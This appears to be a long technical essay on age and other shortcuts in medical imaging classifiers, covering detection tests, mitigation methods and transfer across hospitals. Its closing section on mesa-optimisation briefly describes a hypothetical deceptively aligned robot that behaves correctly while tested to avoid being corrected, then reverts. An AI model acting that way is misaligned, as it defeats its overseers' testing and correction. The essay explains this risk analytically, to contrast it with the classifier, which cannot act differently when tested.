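The clearest results come from PAPILA, the public collection in which the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. It has 420 usable eyes from 210 patients. About 6 or 7% of the eyes from people under 60 have glaucoma, compared with 42 to 47% of those from people aged 70 or over. Sharma tested features from RETFound and Dual-IFM, which were trained on retinal images, and from DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs. Matching by age gave 79 pairs, too few to match by sex as well.

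| Network | Share of variation in age readable from features | AUC lost, all eyes | Average excess $E$, matched eyes | Sets of pairs with an excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 65% | 0.057 | +0.017 | 1 of 20 |
| DINOv2 | 34% | 0.090 | +0.003 | 8 of 20 |
| Dual-IFM | 48% | 0.032 | +0.010 | 1 of 20 |

Removing age and sex information lowered accuracy in all three networks when age predicted glaucoma, but did not detectably lower it when age was not predictive, which is the pattern expected of a shortcut. The classifiers had also learned something about the disease, because they still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, where age and sex alone were no better than guessing. DINOv2 encoded the least age information but lost the most accuracy, so how much a network encoded age was again a poor guide to how much it relied on it.

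The small number of pairs makes it hard to rule out an overlap altogether. In a check with features from an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% confidence interval for the change on matched eyes ran from −0.033 to +0.029. That range would be consistent with an overlap that caused a drop of 0.03, about the same as Dual-IFM's entire drop on all eyes.

In a larger collection, ODIR-5K, the result depended on which characteristics were matched. When Sharma matched its glaucoma patients by age alone, RETFound still had an average excess loss of 0.008, and the excess appeared in 19 of the 20 sets of pairs. This suggested an overlap between glaucoma and ageing, but the excess almost disappeared when Sharma matched by sex too, so the classifier had evidently been using sex. An unrecorded characteristic could mislead the test in the same way, and Sharma did not match by camera or clinic.

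Sharma also tried the test on cases with known answers. In one, Sharma deliberately strengthened the age shortcut by choosing younger healthy patients. This nearly doubled RETFound's loss on all eyes, as described earlier, but hardly changed the test result, the excess on matched eyes (−0.005 compared with −0.006).

An overlap was harder to detect. Sharma created one by shifting the features of diseased eyes half a standard deviation towards those of older eyes. Removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.125 on all eyes, but the excess loss on matched eyes was only 0.007 because the classifier could recover much of the missing information from other features. In chest X-rays, the same change produced a clearer excess loss of 0.024.

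False alarms limit how small an effect the test can detect. Sharma created artificial disease labels that depended partly on age but involved no overlap, and the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2. These errors were as large as 0.005, so Sharma treats anything smaller as inconclusive. The overlap that Sharma had made large measured 0.007, so it was barely detectable. For retinal images, a verdict of "shortcut" therefore does not rule out a moderate biological overlap. The method also comes from a single author, who measured the 0.005 limit on larger datasets than PAPILA.

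Removing age from a model's features with a linear method can leave behind age information that a nonlinear model can use. After Sharma removed age from RETFound's features for ODIR-5K, a small neural network could still distinguish patients aged 60 or over from younger ones with an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.722 before. A disease classifier with more layers might therefore still use age, even though the simple one in the test could not. Kim and colleagues' measurements have the same limitation.

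### A check that needs only scores

A hospital that buys a classifier may have no access to its features. It can still run the classifier on patients whose age and diagnosis it knows. Sharma proposes two statistics for this situation:

$$\rho = \text{rank correlation of score and age among healthy patients}$$

$$D = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{matched}}$$

One test plots the model's score against age among patients without the disease, which shows whether the score rises with age when disease is absent. Another compares the AUC across all patients with the AUC when diseased and healthy patients are matched by age. Any drop shows how much of the original AUC depends on age differences between the two groups.

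Both statistics would show that the classifier in the earlier worked example, which combines age with an unreliable lesion cue, uses age. Among healthy patients, its score averages 66% for the old and 16% for the young, whereas a score based on lesions alone would average about 38% in both groups. Matching patients by age lowers the AUC of the combined score from 0.88 to about 0.63, so $D$ is 0.25. The AUC of the lesion score stays at 0.75, so its $D$ is zero.

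A classifier that correctly treats age as a risk factor gives older healthy people higher scores. A real link between age and disease can therefore explain a rise in scores among healthy patients, although Sharma argues that it can't. In the earlier case where 60% of the diseased and 40% of the healthy are old, the correct score averages 45% among healthy old patients and 30% among healthy young ones. The check can show that the score depends on age, but not whether that dependence is justified. Sharma also concludes that only the matched test can identify the source.

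On PAPILA, $\rho$ was between 0.26 and 0.30 for the three networks, about three times as high as for glaucoma in ODIR-5K, where age is only weakly linked to the disease. Sharma compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest RETFound scores to the ten with the lowest. The patients with high scores were 15 years older on average (68.1 compared with 52.9).

An ophthalmologist who did not know the ages or scores examined the same 20 eyes. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, but the cups were about the same size in both groups. However, among the photographs the ophthalmologist rated for quality, most of the high-scoring ones were fair or poor, and none of the low-scoring ones were. The score may therefore have reflected image quality as well as age. Ten eyes in each group are too few to separate the effects of age and image quality, especially since cataracts are more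 common in older people and could make their photographs less clear.

Developers often fine-tune an existing network, meaning they train it further on their own images, and this can change how much it relies on age. Sharma fine-tuned the last few layers of RETFound on PAPILA three times. $\rho$ rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and $D$ rose from 0.04 to about 0.10. A developer could not have detected this change from the AUC alone, which stayed almost the same (0.826 before, 0.827 to 0.837 after).

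Fine-tuning on ODIR-5K raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, while $D$ stayed at about 0.01 and $\rho$ rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. ODIR-5K is much larger than PAPILA and less skewed by age, so the comparison does not show which of these differences explains the different results.

### Testing at new sites

Researchers usually check whether a classifier works elsewhere by testing it on another hospital's patients. This test exposed the weakness of the Covid-19 networks, and it doesn't require guessing which shortcut a network might be using. However, if patients with the disease were older than those without it at both hospitals, the test would not reveal that a classifier was detecting old age instead of disease.

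A poor result is also hard to interpret, because cameras, patients and diagnostic standards may all have changed at once. Yang and colleagues tested their chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals and looked at 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic. In every combination, models with a higher AUC at the original hospital tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups at the original hospital had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere, but in five other combinations the correlation was negative.

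A gap between groups can appear when a model is used on new patients. One of Yang and colleagues' models, trained on patients from California, wrongly declared men and women healthy at almost equal rates. On patients from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The test did not show what the model was responding to.

Uneven results across groups may come from the test patients rather than the model. Glocker and colleagues tested models trained on different data, from Boston and California, on the same patients and found similar performance differences between racial groups. They resampled the test patients so that each group had a similar mix of ages and rate of disease. This removed most of the differences for the label "no finding", but some remained for fluid around the lungs. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical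 Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, also warns that a performance gap does not establish that a model uses a patient characteristic.

### Heat maps and edited images

Saliency maps, often called heat maps, worked well for showing that a model used the letters on the Covid-19 X-rays, because a person could see that the letters had nothing to do with the lungs. They are less useful for age, which leaves no such separate mark on a retina.

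Saliency maps can also be unreliable. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones. Such maps must mostly reflect patterns in the images, such as edges, rather than what the network learned. Experts also have to look through many maps to find a recurring cue, and *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut may not show up in every image even when a model uses it consistently.

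*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines the maps from a whole dataset, so nobody has to recognise the cue by eye. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the characteristic in question. The method divides the images into regions and, for each network, ranks the regions by their typical importance. It then uses the balanced network's ranking to predict the other two, removes the predicted part from each, and calculates the correlation between the remainders. A high correlation means that the tested network gives unusual weight to the regions that reveal the characteristic.

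The researchers tried this on chest X-rays with sex as the shortcut. In a set of 10,000 training images, all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and all those without it were men, with 50 exceptions. The correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added exceptions. Encoding was less informative. In the first type of network, the AUC for reading sex from the features was 0.92 with the skewed data and 0.91 with balanced data, though in the second it fell from 0.88 to 0.76.

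Achara and colleagues did not test age, and the method would be harder to apply to retinal photographs. The method assumes that a given region shows roughly the same anatomy in every image, but retinal vessels branch differently in each person. It would also work less well if the signs of age and disease occurred in the same regions, because the ranking identifies the regions a network uses but not the information it takes from them.

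Editing an image and checking whether the score changes gives stronger evidence, as the experiment with the swapped letters showed. *RoentMod* describes using image generators to alter X-rays according to written instructions. In principle, a similar tool could make a healthy retina look older. But if the generator learned from photographs in which most old eyes were diseased, it might add signs of disease along with signs of age. A higher score would then not show which the classifier had used.

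## How reliance on age can be reduced

A hospital that finds that its classifier relies on age can change the training photographs, the training method, or the trained network. Almost all of these remedies require the age of every patient in the training set, and one also requires the age of every new patient.

### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to photograph more young patients with the disease and more old patients without it. The invented hospital has 800 old and 200 young patients with the disease, and 200 old and 800 young patients without it. Adding 600 patients to each of the two smaller groups would bring all four groups to 800, and age would no longer predict the label. The new patients would have to come from the same clinics as the others, or the network could learn to recognise which clinic a photograph came from instead.

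Matching achieves the same balance by leaving patients out. The hospital would keep 200 patients from each of the four groups and discard the other 1,200. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) also used matching in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. They wanted to know whether retinopathy looks different in women and men, so they trained networks to recognise the sex of patients who all had the disease. They matched the sexes on age, ethnicity, severity of retinopathy and HbA1c to stop the network from using differences in these factors to recognise sex (VCHRI, *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention*, 2026). After matching and the removal of poor photographs, 2,967 of 9,944 images remained.

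The match was close, but the women were 1.7 years older on average, and 240 photographs of men came from patients recorded as Caucasian, compared with only 136 of women. These remaining differences may have contributed a little to the networks' AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. A retinopathy classifier would instead need diseased patients matched with healthy patients of the same age. Severity could not be part of this match because healthy patients have no retinopathy to grade.

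Reweighting keeps every patient but makes some count more than others in the average loss. To break the link between age $a$ and label $y$, the hospital gives each patient the weight

$$w(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

where each $P$ is a share of the training data. Old diseased patients make up 40% of the collection, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.625. Young diseased patients make up 10%, so theirs is 2.5. The weights for healthy patients are the other way round, 2.5 for the old and 0.625 for the young. Applied to the worked example with the 75% lesion cue, they give these totals:

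| Patient | Diseased | Healthy | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, lesion registered | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| Old, no lesion | 125 | 375 | 25% |
| Young, lesion registered | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| Young, no lesion | 125 | 375 | 25% |

Age no longer changes the chance of disease, so a patient with a lesion now has a 75% chance whether young or old. Before, a young patient with a lesion had a 43% chance.

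Reweighting the patients lowers the AUC on held-out images from the same hospital from 0.88 to 0.75, because age still predicts the label there, but raises it from about 0.63 to 0.75 in a clinic where age and disease are unrelated. A test that used only the hospital's own images would therefore make reweighting look harmful. Uneven weights also make averages less precise. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, averages over the 2,000 weighted patients are only about as precise as averages over 1,280 equally weighted ones.

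Resampling, which shows the network the rare patients more often, has the same effect on average. For either method, the groups must be defined by age and diagnosis together. Equalising the age groups alone would change nothing here, since the hospital already has 1,000 old and 1,000 young patients.

Neither method can help if a group is empty, as in the Covid-19 collection whose normal images all came from children. Both can also fail when a network memorises its exceptions. Once every patient's loss is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 2.5 hardly changes the total.

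### Changing how the network trains

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, training can concentrate on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This method, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the network weights $w$ that achieve

$$\min_w \max_g L_g(w)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In the worked example, the score that combines age with lesions has an average loss of 0.20 for typical patients and 1.28 for the exceptions. The score based on lesions alone has a loss of 0.56 in all four groups, and no other score has a lower loss in its worst group. Worst-group training would therefore choose it, even though the average loss over the whole collection rises from 0.42 to 0.56.

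Memorisation can make this method fail too. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to improve. They had to add a stronger penalty on large weights or stop training early. With these changes, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

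Gradient reversal is meant to remove information about age from a model's features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it to make features similar across different sources of data. Applied to age, it works like Brown and colleagues' test with a negative $\gamma$. A layer passes the features to the age output unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that come back by $-\lambda$. Training therefore improves the age output's predictions while pushing the shared layers towards features that make age harder for it to predict. A different age output might still predict age from those features, because the shared layers are trained only against this one.

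Kurian and colleagues compared several remedies on their two chest X-ray tasks. They also made the training patients increasingly young and the test patients increasingly old. The table shows their measure of age dependence, the percentage change per decade described earlier, without a deliberate age shift and with the strongest shift.

| Training method | Enlarged heart, no shift | Enlarged heart, strongest shift | Fluid, no shift | Fluid, strongest shift |
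|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 32.3 | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Equal numbers of each age per step | 30.9 | 38.0 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
| Worst age group | 21.3 | 35.9 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gradient reversal | 21.7 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Extra weight on early errors | 24.2 | 30.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Penalty on the age trend | 17.7 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

Gradient reversal lost most of its benefit under the strongest shift. Equalising ages gave worse results for an enlarged heart than ordinary training, which can happen because equalising ages does not break the link between age and diagnosis. The worst-group method also used groups defined by age alone, in ten-year bands.

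The penalty in the last row is Kurian and colleagues' own method. At each step, it fits a straight line to the errors against age, separately for diseased and healthy patients, and penalises the square of the slope. The penalty has less influence when the images in a step cover a narrow range of ages. The method has an advantage in this comparison because it reduces nearly the same quantity that the table measures. As mentioned earlier, it lowered AUC only slightly, which is a more independent point in its favour. Giving extra weight to early errors lowered AUC far more, by 2.8 points for an enlarged heart and 3.6 for fluid.

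Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) first trains the network as usual, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The features stay the same, but the retrained layer can give more weight to those that indicate disease. For large networks trained on everyday photographs, the retraining took minutes on one graphics processor.

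The small set can be hard to assemble. If the hospital held back 400 of its patients, only about 40 would be young with the disease and 40 old without it, so a set with equal numbers from all four groups would have 160 patients to retrain a last layer that may have a thousand weights or more. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the number of usable examples can be very small when the spurious correlation is strong. The method also assumes that evidence of disease reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard it earlier. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, which improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several benchmarks.

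### Separating the features

Another family of methods divides a network's features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two parts, the training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the average loss for predicting the disease from $z_1$ and the shortcut from $z_2$, and $D$ measures dependence. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which checks whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. Another is mutual information, which a separate network has to estimate during training.

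*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares these methods on three datasets. In one, networks had to detect fluid in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In another, they had to detect drusen, deposits beneath the retina, in cross-sectional scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The third used handwritten digits, with thick or thin strokes as the shortcut. In every training set, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The researchers then tested the networks on the original test images, on a balanced set, and on a set in which the link was reversed. The table gives AUCs and the time each method needed on the X-rays.

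| Method | X-rays, original | X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed | Minutes, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

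Rebalancing here means resampling by label and shortcut together, the method that works in the hospital example. On the X-rays, rebalancing produced almost all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by 0.01, far less than the variation between training runs. On the retinal scans, the combination was clearly better on average than rebalancing alone, though the results of rebalancing alone varied widely from run to run.

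Two networks with nearly the same AUC can encode very different amounts of the shortcut. On a balanced set of X-rays, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the disease features 85% of the time after ordinary training, 69% after gradient reversal, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after combining both methods. Guessing would give 50%.

Müller and Berens did not test age, and a 95% link is stronger than the hospital's 80%. The remedies had less to correct when the link was weaker. On the digits, they brought no substantial gain with links of up to 85%, although several helped on the X-rays with links between 70% and 85%. For retinopathy and age, the closest evidence is Fernandes and colleagues' attempt at separation, which had mixed results.

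### Correcting a finished network

A hospital can also remove age from the features of a trained network and fit a new disease classifier to what remains. Sharma's projection, described earlier as a test, removes one direction from the features. A stricter method called LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover age or sex. On PAPILA, LEACE lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.054 to 0.124 across the three networks, and by more than the projection did in each. Neither method stops a nonlinear classifier from recovering age.

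Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network alone and correct its scores. Ordinary training tends to adjust the scores in each group to how common the disease was in that group. If $\pi_g$ is that share for group $g$ and $\pi^*$ is a common share chosen for everyone, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \times \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

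In the hospital's collection, 80% of the old patients and 20% of the young ones have the disease. With $\pi^* = 0.5$, the formula divides old patients' odds of disease by 4 and multiplies young patients' odds by 4. For a young patient with a lesion, the odds rise from 0.75 to 3 and the probability from 43% to 75%, the same result as reweighting. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on held-out images.

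The correction was tested on networks that detect a collapsed lung, with chest drains as the shortcut. On X-rays where the usual link between drains and collapsed lungs was reversed, an ordinary network had an AUC of only 0.23, meaning it mostly ranked patients the wrong way round. The correction raised this to 0.73, but on X-rays where the link held, it lowered the AUC from almost 1.00 to 0.73. Retraining the last layer gave 0.45 on the reversed X-rays and 0.81 on the others. The test set had only 100 X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement from 0.23 to 0.73 is too large to be chance.

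The network's features evidently contained evidence of disease that its scores did not reflect. If the same is true of the hospital's classifier, its features may contain evidence of the 28-year-old's haemorrhage, and correcting for her age could reveal it. If the classifier never learned to detect haemorrhages, rescaling its scores will not help her. The correction also requires knowing the patient's group each time someone uses the classifier. A hospital has a patient's age on file, but someone has to look at the X-ray to check for a chest drain.

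### Why a correction may not carry over to another hospital

Yang and colleagues' study is the largest test of whether such corrections last. Its earlier version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes 3,456 models trained on X-rays from Boston. They cover four labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods and twelve settings, with three runs of each combination. The researchers tested the models on five other X-ray collections and also trained models on photographs of skin and of the retina.

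The link between encoding and gaps in error rates, described earlier for age and "no finding", also appeared for other labels and characteristics. The correlation was 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Gaps between age groups were the largest, up to 30 percentage points in X-rays. In retinal photographs, the gap was 43 points between age groups and 3 points between the sexes. In skin images, all the gaps were below 2 points.

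Within the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Worst-group training and gradient reversal could close this gap with little change in AUC. Corrections also made the retinal models fairer with little loss of performance.

At other hospitals, the models that had been fairest in Boston were often not the fairest. Besides the five negative correlations between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere mentioned earlier, three more of the 16 combinations showed only a weak positive one. A simple identity explains how this can happen:

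$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$$

Here $G$ is the difference between two groups' error rates, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are how much each group's error rate changes at the new hospital. Correcting a model in Boston reduces $G_{\text{old}}$ but does not control the other two terms, which depend on the new hospital's patients and equipment.

A developer may have to choose a model without seeing the new hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and characteristic, choosing the model that encoded the least about the patient led to smaller gaps than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Gradient reversal had the smallest average gap of the six methods, though Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes its advantage over worst-group training as slight. She quotes Haoran Zhang, one of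 the researchers, who advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and to train their own models if they have enough data.

### When age is useful information

These results seem to favour removing as much information about age as possible. The objection is that age can be medically informative, and Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use a known bound to show what its complete removal costs. If the features contain no trace of age, the classifier must flag the same share $q$ of old and young patients. If a share $\pi_{\text{old}}$ of the old patients are diseased, at least $|q - \pi_{\text{old}}|$ of them get a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the young. The two error rates therefore satisfy

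$$e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{young}} \geq |\pi_{\text{old}} - \pi_{\text{young}}|$$

Suppose half the patients are diseased in the clinic considered earlier, where 60% of the diseased and 40% of the healthy are old. Then 60% of the old and 40% of the young have the disease, and the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. This holds even for a network that could detect every lesion perfectly, because it would have to leave some real lesions unreported or report some false ones.

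A weaker requirement avoids this. Diseased patients must get the same range of scores at every age, and so must healthy patients. The classifier may then flag more old patients if more of them are ill. A score based on the 75% lesion cue alone meets this requirement, but the same score corresponds to different risks at different ages. In this clinic, a patient with a lesion scores 75% at any age, while the true chance of disease is 82% for the old and 67% for the young. Yang and colleagues measured a similar conflict in predictions of "no finding". Models with smaller gaps in error rates between ages tended to have larger gaps in the accuracy of their probabilities (a correlation of −0.85).

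The requirement can also hide differences in severity. If young patients have milder disease than old ones, and both groups are given the same range of scores, the same score will indicate milder disease in a young patient than in an old one.

Whether a classifier should use age therefore depends on the link between age and disease where doctors will use it. In this clinic, the lesion score has an AUC of 0.75, and a score that also gives age its correct weight has 0.79. The hospital's original score, which gives age too much weight, has 0.72. Where age and disease are unrelated, the lesion score is the best of the three. The hospital can aim for the clinic's link instead of no link by using the weights

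$$w(a, y) = \frac{P_{\text{clinic}}(a, y)}{P_{\text{training}}(a, y)}$$

These give a young patient with a lesion the correct 67%. The hospital needs figures from the clinic to calculate them, because its own collection is skewed. It would also have to update them if the link changed.

Parikh and colleagues tested both requirements on five collections of tabular data and two chest X-ray tasks, with sex or race as the characteristic. They removed half the positive cases from one group to increase the difference between groups in how common the outcome was. On Dutch census data, the strict requirement lowered AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The weaker requirement lowered AUC only to 0.89 and narrowed the gap to 0.03.

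The X-rays did not show the same harm. For fluid in the lungs, even the strict method narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 and lowered AUC by only 0.01. But it did not remove sex completely, and a separate classifier could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that removal methods succeeded in earlier studies because they too removed only the excess. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models encoding less demographic information were fairer at new hospitals. Because accurate and fair prediction may require some information about the patient, Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping the minimum needed instead of removing all of it.

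### Shortcuts that nobody recorded

Age is relatively easy to correct for because hospitals record it. Suppose the invented hospital also used two cameras but didn't record which one took each photograph. In both age groups, the first camera took 80% of the photographs of diseased patients and 20% of those of healthy patients. Reweighting by age multiplies the weight of every young diseased patient by 2.5, whichever camera took the photograph, so knowing that a photograph came from the first camera still multiplies the odds of disease by 4.

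If the hospital hasn't recorded which camera took each image, it can't balance the groups, find the one where the classifier performs worst, or train an output to recognise the camera and then reverse its gradients. It also can't check whether a remedy has worked, because it doesn't know which patients to compare. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when researchers suppress the one they know about, as the knee X-ray networks did.

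Some methods need no such record. One trains a first network, finds the patients it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round. If the first network relied on the camera, many of those patients will be ones for whom the camera suggested the wrong diagnosis. But others will have faint lesions or wrong labels, and giving wrong labels extra weight harms training. Margin-control losses don't need a record either, though they left many errors in the worst groups. If a shortcut always matches the diagnosis, as in the Covid-19 images from two separate sources, neither method can use the labels to distinguish it from a sign of disease.

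If a dataset has no labels for a suspected shortcut, researchers can sometimes create them. The main X-ray collection that Kina and Petersen used did not record which patients had chest drains. They trained a network to recognise drains, using labels that other researchers had made for some of the images. They then applied it to the rest and kept only the images with the highest and lowest scores. They could do this because earlier studies had identified drains as a shortcut.

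## Why the error comes from training and not from an agent

Gradient descent lowers the average loss of the hospital's classifier on the labelled photographs, and the function it produces gives higher scores to older eyes. The classifier does not literally "optimise age", because it does nothing to make anyone older or to bring more old patients to the clinic.

When researchers removed one cue from the knee X-rays, the networks trained to predict who drinks beer learned another, because training on the altered images favoured whatever cue still lowered the loss. Loose wording can make this sound like evasion, but the networks had no stake in the result.

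### What training optimises and what a model optimises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised for from what the system itself optimises, if anything. A bottle cap, one of their examples, keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimising, by searching through possible designs. Similarly, training gives image classifiers a low error rate, but the classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization".

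Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights and scores them by their loss. They call gradient descent the base optimiser and the loss its base objective. A trained model that also meets the definition is a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix chosen as the opposite of "meta", and the objective inside it is its mesa-objective.

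They also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because an objective that gives 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else fits its behaviour perfectly.

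In the retinopathy example, gradient descent is the base optimiser and the average loss on the labelled photographs is the base objective. The classifier computes a score for each photograph using the same sequence of multiplications and additions. It does not compare plans or predict what would follow from each possible answer, so it is not a mesa-optimiser and has no mesa-objective.

Many classifiers compute a score for each of two labels and report the label with the higher score, but this does not make them optimisers. The scores are already the network's answer, and the network contains no separate objective for judging the labels. One could call the comparison a search through two options, but by that standard almost every classifier would be an optimiser.

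The classifier has several possible behavioural objectives. "Give old eyes high scores" and "give diseased eyes high scores" both fit its behaviour on most of the hospital's photographs, and the first fits better only in exceptions such as the 28-year-old. Age is the classifier's objective only in this behavioural sense.

### Why a classifier has little use for search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour a mesa-optimiser. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The total optimisation behind the model's behaviour in any one situation is

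$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Here $P$ is the amount of optimisation that training performs, and $N$ is the number of situations that each need completely different behaviour. The trained model performs $x$ bits of search each time it runs, and $f(x)$ is the amount of optimisation training needs to produce a model that can search this much. Training must divide the remaining optimisation among all $N$ situations, while the model can use all its search on the current one.

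Suppose $f(x) = 10x$. Each bit of search then adds 1 to the total and takes away $10/N$, so search raises the total only if $N$ is greater than 10. In chess, positions vary so much that the strongest programs discussed in the paper search through possible moves. For retinopathy, a single rule for recognising lesions works for every photograph, so $N$ is close to 1 and search would waste training effort. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that $N$ is vague, so the model gives a reason to expect no search in a classifier but does not prove there is none.

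In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger guessed that most systems trained at the time had no such internal search. He added that nobody could examine networks well enough to be sure.

The distinction affects how far a hospital can trust its tests. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes a hypothetical robot trained to throw strawberries into a bucket. Because the bucket gleamed in the sun during training, the robot learns to throw them at the brightest object around, which at night is a streetlight. If the robot only carries out learned responses, a test at night reveals the fault and more training can correct it. A robot that plans ahead might use the bucket during the test to avoid being corrected, then go back to the streetlight later.

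The hospital's classifier cannot behave differently when it is being tested. Its score depends only on the photograph, so the same photograph gets the same score in a test and in the clinic. A test may still miss the fault for other reasons.

### In what sense it is an optimisation error

One could still call the failure an "optimisation error", since optimisation produced it. In learning theory, however, the term has a narrower meaning. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible rule into three parts:

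$$\underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

$E(f)$ is the expected loss of a rule $f$ on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The best possible rule is $f^*$, and $f^*_F$ is the best rule the chosen type of model can compute. The rule with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples is $f_n$, and $\tilde f_n$ is the rule training reached. Bottou and Bousquet average each part of the error over possible training sets.

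Optimisation error means that training stopped short of the lowest loss it could have reached. A hospital with a few thousand photographs will usually run out of data before computing time. Bottou and Bousquet call problems like this small-scale. Longer training can make the optimisation error in such problems negligible.

The linear model of Puli and colleagues, described earlier, had a training loss of about $10^{-9}$ and still relied on the shortcut. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures optimisation error as the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible, so the model's optimisation error was at most about $10^{-9}$. Bottou and Bousquet's version is harder to apply here because it assumes that a single rule has the lowest training loss. When many rules fit the training data equally well, their formula does not determine which one is $f_n$.

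The linear model's mistakes mostly belong to other categories. Its accuracy on typical patients and on exceptions implies that it would be right about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time on new patients with the same share of exceptions as the training data. The other 16% is estimation error, because a linear model could have computed the lesion rule and the training loss was almost zero. The further drop to below 40% on the actual test set fits none of the three parts, because all three assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and the test examples did not.

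In the worked example with 2,000 patients and an unreliable lesion cue, the best possible score for the hospital's own patients combines age with lesions and has a loss of 0.42. If a network learned this score exactly, all three errors would be zero. The score based on lesions alone works better in a clinic where age and disease are unrelated, but it would count as faulty in this framework, with an excess loss of 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.14.

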